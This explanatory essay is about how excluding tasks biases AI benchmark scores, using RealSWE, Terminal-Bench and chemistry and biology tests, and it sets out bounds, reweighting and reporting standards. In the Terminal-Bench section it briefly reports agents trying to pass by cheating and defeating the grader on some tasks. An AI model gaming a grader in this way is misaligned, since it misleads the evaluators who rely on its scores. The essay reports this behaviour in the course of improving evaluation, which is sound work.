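Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, tested how well coding agents handle the short, casual requests that real users type. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and rewrote each one with more or less information. They could use only tasks that included every kind of information they wanted to vary, such as the behaviour the user expected. Of 1,229 tasks, 403 qualified, and a quality check removed 22 of those. That left 381 tasks, with 848 (69%) excluded.

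Tasks with such complete descriptions might have been easier than the rest, so Kim and colleagues compared the two groups:

| | Selected | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 381 | 848 |
| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Lines changed in the original fix, mean | 134 | 94 |
| Lines changed in the original fix, median | 62 | 38 |
| Source projects | 21 | 23 |
| Effective number of projects | 13.9 | 11.0 |

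(The effective number is how many equally represented projects would give the same concentration. It is lower for the excluded tasks mainly because 22.5% of them come from Django.)

The tasks that Kim and colleagues selected understate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. The model scored 53.9% on them but would score 60.2% on all 1,229 tasks. By the formula for bias, the error is 0.69 × (53.9 − 63.0), or about −6 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that their selection isn't biased because the selected tasks are no easier, smaller or more concentrated, but a selection that favours hard tasks is biased too. The error hardly affects the study's main result, which compares different wordings of the same tasks, but it is about as large as the average drop of 6.4 points that realistic wording caused.

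An evaluator can compare patch size and source without running anything, even for tasks whose software no longer works, but these only hint at difficulty. Success rates directly measure the gap between selected and excluded tasks, but only for the model tested. Kim and colleagues ran seven models on the selected tasks but report results for only one on the excluded tasks, so their comparison can't show whether the gap changes as models improve. To estimate the error in measured growth, an evaluator would need results from at least one weak and one strong model.

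The comparison also covers only the last filter, so it excludes the tasks that OpenAI removed when it made Verified. Kim and colleagues also considered a third benchmark, DeepSWE, but only 19 of its 113 tasks had the required information, and a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of those 19. If the model failed all 113, adding them to the pool would lower its overall score from 60% to 55% and shrink the bias from six points to one. The measured bias depends heavily on which tasks an evaluator counts as candidates.

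### Limits when nobody ran the excluded tasks

Suppose a suite has *N* tasks and an evaluator runs *n* of them, of which the model solves *s*. The other *N* − *n* tasks would add no successes if the model failed them all, and *N* − *n* successes if it solved them all. The score on the full set must therefore lie between

s / N and (s + N − n) / N

The gap between these limits always equals the share of tasks excluded. A perfect score on 35 of 40 security challenges implies a score of 87.5–100% on all 40. A score of 50% on 107 of 279 virology questions implies about 19–81% on the full set.

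These limits are hard to dispute because they require no assumptions about the missing tasks, but they are often too wide to be useful. Testing a small random sample of the missing tasks narrows the range a lot. If the evaluator ran 40 of the 172 remaining virology questions, chosen at random, and the model solved 30% of them, the estimate for the full set would be 38%, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points, which would reduce the range from 62 points to 18.

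The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. If a share *e* of the tasks is missing, a model that scores higher on the remaining tasks is certain to score higher on the full set only if its lead exceeds *e* / (1 − *e*). This threshold is about 14 percentage points when 12.5% of the tasks are missing. When half or more are missing, no lead is large enough to guarantee that the model would also score higher on the full set.

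*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives a less demanding test. Dividing a model's lead on the kept tasks by the share of tasks excluded shows how much smaller the lead would have to be on the excluded tasks for the overall order to reverse. If a model leads by 10 points and 69% of the tasks are missing, the lead would have to fall by 14.5 points on the missing tasks, so the other model would have to be 4.5 points ahead on them. An expert may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

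Li also audited ten benchmarks from older areas of machine learning, such as product recommendation, and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of their possible units. Li could recover the missing units for one of them, a test about relations between words. Restoring them reversed the order of only one of 15 pairs of models, and did so on one measure of success but not another. This is mildly reassuring about rankings, but not about the scores.

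### Reweighting the tasks that remain

If a rule has changed the mix of tasks, an evaluator can try to correct for the change. The evaluator sorts the kept tasks into groups, measures the success rate in each group, and averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of the target population instead of its share of the suite.

RealSWE's figures make it possible to check how well this works. Bug fixes are 69% of the 1,229 tasks but only half of the selected ones, and the rest are requests for new features. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 59.4% of the selected bug fixes and 48.3% of the feature requests. Weighting these rates by the original mix gives

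0.69 × 59.4% + 0.31 × 48.3% ≈ 56%

The correction raises the score from 54% to 56%, but the true figure is 60%. It removes only a third of the error because the excluded tasks were also easier in ways the two groups don't capture.

Grouping by difficulty may work better. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), researchers rewrote test questions in different styles and dropped the rewrites that changed the meaning, which happened more often with hard questions. The paper groups the original questions by models' average score and gives each difficulty level the weight it had in the original set. This requires model results on the original versions of the questions whose rewrites were dropped. When nobody has run models on the excluded tasks, an evaluator has to use a substitute measure of difficulty, such as human working time or patch size.

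Reweighting can't correct for a kind of task that is missing from the suite entirely. For example, no weighting of METR's terminal tasks can show how well a model uses a mouse. Each group of tasks is weighted by its share of the target population divided by its share of the suite. If 40% of the target population needs human judgment and no task in the suite does, the weight is 0.4 divided by zero. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which uses such weights to predict scores on new benchmarks, therefore assumes that the existing tasks cover everything in the target. An evaluator who ignores the missing group and scales the others up to 100% in effect assumes that the model does as well on it as on the rest.

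A nearly empty group is almost as bad as an empty one. If two tasks out of 100 have to represent 40% of the target, each counts for 20 points of the final score. Gaps in difficulty cause a similar problem. According to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), a suite can miss an improvement entirely within a range of difficulty where it has no tasks, and even benchmarks with hundreds of items have such gaps.

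Another approach is to predict the missing results from other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method estimates one capability number for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It can then use these estimates to predict the missing scores.

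The predictions are fairly good for benchmarks with many results but inaccurate for specialised models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Because the method assumes a single capability, it could easily miss such differences, which are the main reason to worry about excluded kinds of task. The method also requires results from some models on the missing test, and Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that nearly every model fails.

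### What a bootstrap interval covers

Evaluators often calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap. A program draws tasks at random from the existing suite, allowing repeats, to make a new suite of the same size, then recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. This imitates drawing another suite from the same source under the same rules. Tasks that the rules exclude can't appear in the redrawn suites, so the interval doesn't account for the effect of excluding them.

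DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53.9% on the 381 selected tasks, and a simple bootstrap would give an interval of roughly 49% to 59%. Its score on the full pool, 60.2%, is just outside that interval. Kim and colleagues redraw whole software projects instead of single tasks in their own comparisons, because tasks from the same project resemble one another. Doing so here would probably widen the interval, perhaps enough to include 60%, but the extra width would reflect differences between projects, not the effect of the selection rule. Collecting more tasks under the same rule would narrow the interval without removing the selection bias.

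Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it accounts for chance in which questions were included. *New Report*, a summary of this work by the US standards agency NIST, notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Neither measure covers questions that differ in kind from those in the benchmark, so an evaluator should report the score limits for missing tasks alongside the interval.

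### Tasks that every agent failed

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator could examine unsolved tasks instead of deleting them. Terminal-Bench tests agents on work at a command line. The team had the full production record of the benchmark's third version, with 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. There were 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed.

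The record included three kinds of control run. In one, a program carried out the author's own solution, which the grader should accept. In another, it submitted nothing, which the grader should reject. In the third, an agent tried to pass by any means available, including cheating. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each task in the first category that fitted:

| Check, in order | Tasks |
|---|---|
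| The author's solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
| There is firm evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the grader | 4 |
| The author's solution passed every time someone ran it | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

Two of the tasks illustrate the difference. On one, agents failed all 33 attempts, typically after producing about 275,000 tokens, although the task author's solution worked. On the other, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent had done any real work. A leaderboard lists both tasks at 0%.

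78 of the 125 tasks, or 62%, seem to be solvable but too hard for the agents. A rule that deleted every unsolved task would have removed them along with the faulty ones. The evidence for many of them is weak, since only 25 had at least two successful runs of the author's solution.

A deeper weakness, which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the task author's solution shows that the grader accepts one answer, but not that a solver could work out from the instructions what the grader requires. The scikit-learn task in SWE-bench, which required a warning in exact words that the description never gave, would easily pass this check. Asking a second person to solve the task from the instructions alone would catch such faults, but would bring back the cost of human testing.

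Success rates alone can't distinguish hard tasks from faulty ones. Among 555 proposed tasks left out of the benchmark, agents passed an average of 17% of attempts on the ambiguous tasks and 18% on those with broken or unpredictable setups. A sound but difficult task could have similar rates. The most common reason for rejection was that a task was too easy, and excluding easy tasks lowers scores.

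### What STREAM would reveal

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets. It has 28 criteria, which cover matters such as the threat, the grading and the human comparison, and readers can use it to score a developer's report. Three of the criteria bear on exclusions:

- The report must give the number of questions the model answered. For full credit, it must also give the number in the original test and explain how the developer chose the subset.
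- For full credit, it must explain how the test's makers handled questions with ambiguous answers, for example by dropping those on which experts disagreed.
- For full credit, it must mention any major limits on the test's relevance to the threat.

A report that met these criteria would show that a developer had run only 107 of 279 questions, and why, but it would show much less about what the test's makers removed before publication. A developer that ran every biology question in WMDP could get full credit for the question count without mentioning the 122 questions the makers withheld as sensitive. The third criterion might prompt a sentence about missing pathogens, but STREAM doesn't require developers to report how many candidate tasks there were, how many each rule removed, or any results on the removed tasks. STREAM also doesn't cover uplift trials or cyber tests, though McCaslin and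 colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields.

Even so, STREAM asks for more than developers were publishing when it came out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared it with the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the criteria weren't met by any of the three reports. The o3 and Gemini reports also used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test with a slightly different set of questions.

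One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI's report showed no progress from the older o1 to o3 on the virology test, where both scored 59% in a format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio tested both models with its all-or-nothing scoring, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

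Newer guidance asks evaluators to describe what a test excludes, but not to count the tasks they rejected. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells them to acknowledge any aspects of a capability that a test excludes. It also warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, and recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

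### A minimal exclusion report

Four pieces of information would let readers estimate most of the biases described so far: the number of candidate tasks, the number that each rule removed, model results on the excluded tasks that still run, and a dated list of the tasks in the suite. RealSWE already comes close, and its figures fit in a small table:

| Step | Removed | Left | Success on removed tasks |
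|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the two source benchmarks | | 1,231 | |
| Neither a bug fix nor a feature request | 2 | 1,229 | Not given |
| Missing a required kind of information | 826 | 403 | 63.0% for these two steps together |
| Failed the quality check | 22 | 381 | |

A better version would report results separately for each rule and for at least two models of different strength. It would also give the number of removed tasks that the evaluator considered faulty. Without that number, an evaluator who collected many faulty tasks and then deleted them would seem to have excluded more of the target population than one who collected none.

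Other researchers already publish parts of such a report. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) includes a table of eligible tasks, selection methods and exclusions. The table shows that running only two of the websites in the WebArena benchmark cut it from 812 tasks to 367. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports 599 candidate tasks and names the three models whose low scores decided which tasks stayed. The names matter because such a filter can bias results against the models used in it. Li proves this for a similar filter, in which each model's success or failure on a question counts as a vote on that question.

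The list needs a date because suites change, as METR's did in January 2026, and because the original candidates may disappear. Li couldn't calculate the excluded share for three of the ten benchmarks, one of which came from a 2013 database that nobody distributes any more.

Testing a model on excluded tasks can be inexpensive if the tasks still run. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about 3 cents per task in RealSWE, so three attempts at all 848 excluded tasks would cost around $77. Terminal-Bench runs averaged just under $4 each, so three attempts at a random 50 excluded tasks would cost about $550. Repairing broken environments or paying experts for week-long human baselines costs far more. For tasks that need such work, evaluators may only be able to afford to report how many were excluded and the limits on the full-set score.

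Leaks into training data are a more serious problem. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute, recommends keeping part of every test set private and warns that evaluators must withhold a large part to reduce the risk substantially. But counts and average scores don't reveal any answers. The dated list can identify tasks by code numbers or by digital fingerprints calculated from each task's text. The fingerprints would keep the tasks secret but show later whether anyone had changed them.

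Hazardous biology questions require more secrecy, but the numbers are usually safe to share, as WMDP did for the questions it withheld. ISED suggests giving the public a general description and sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies such as governments. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out dangerous details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them. Where even a list of the missing topics would be dangerous, the public can learn only that the test has a gap, and a government institute would have to judge how large it is.
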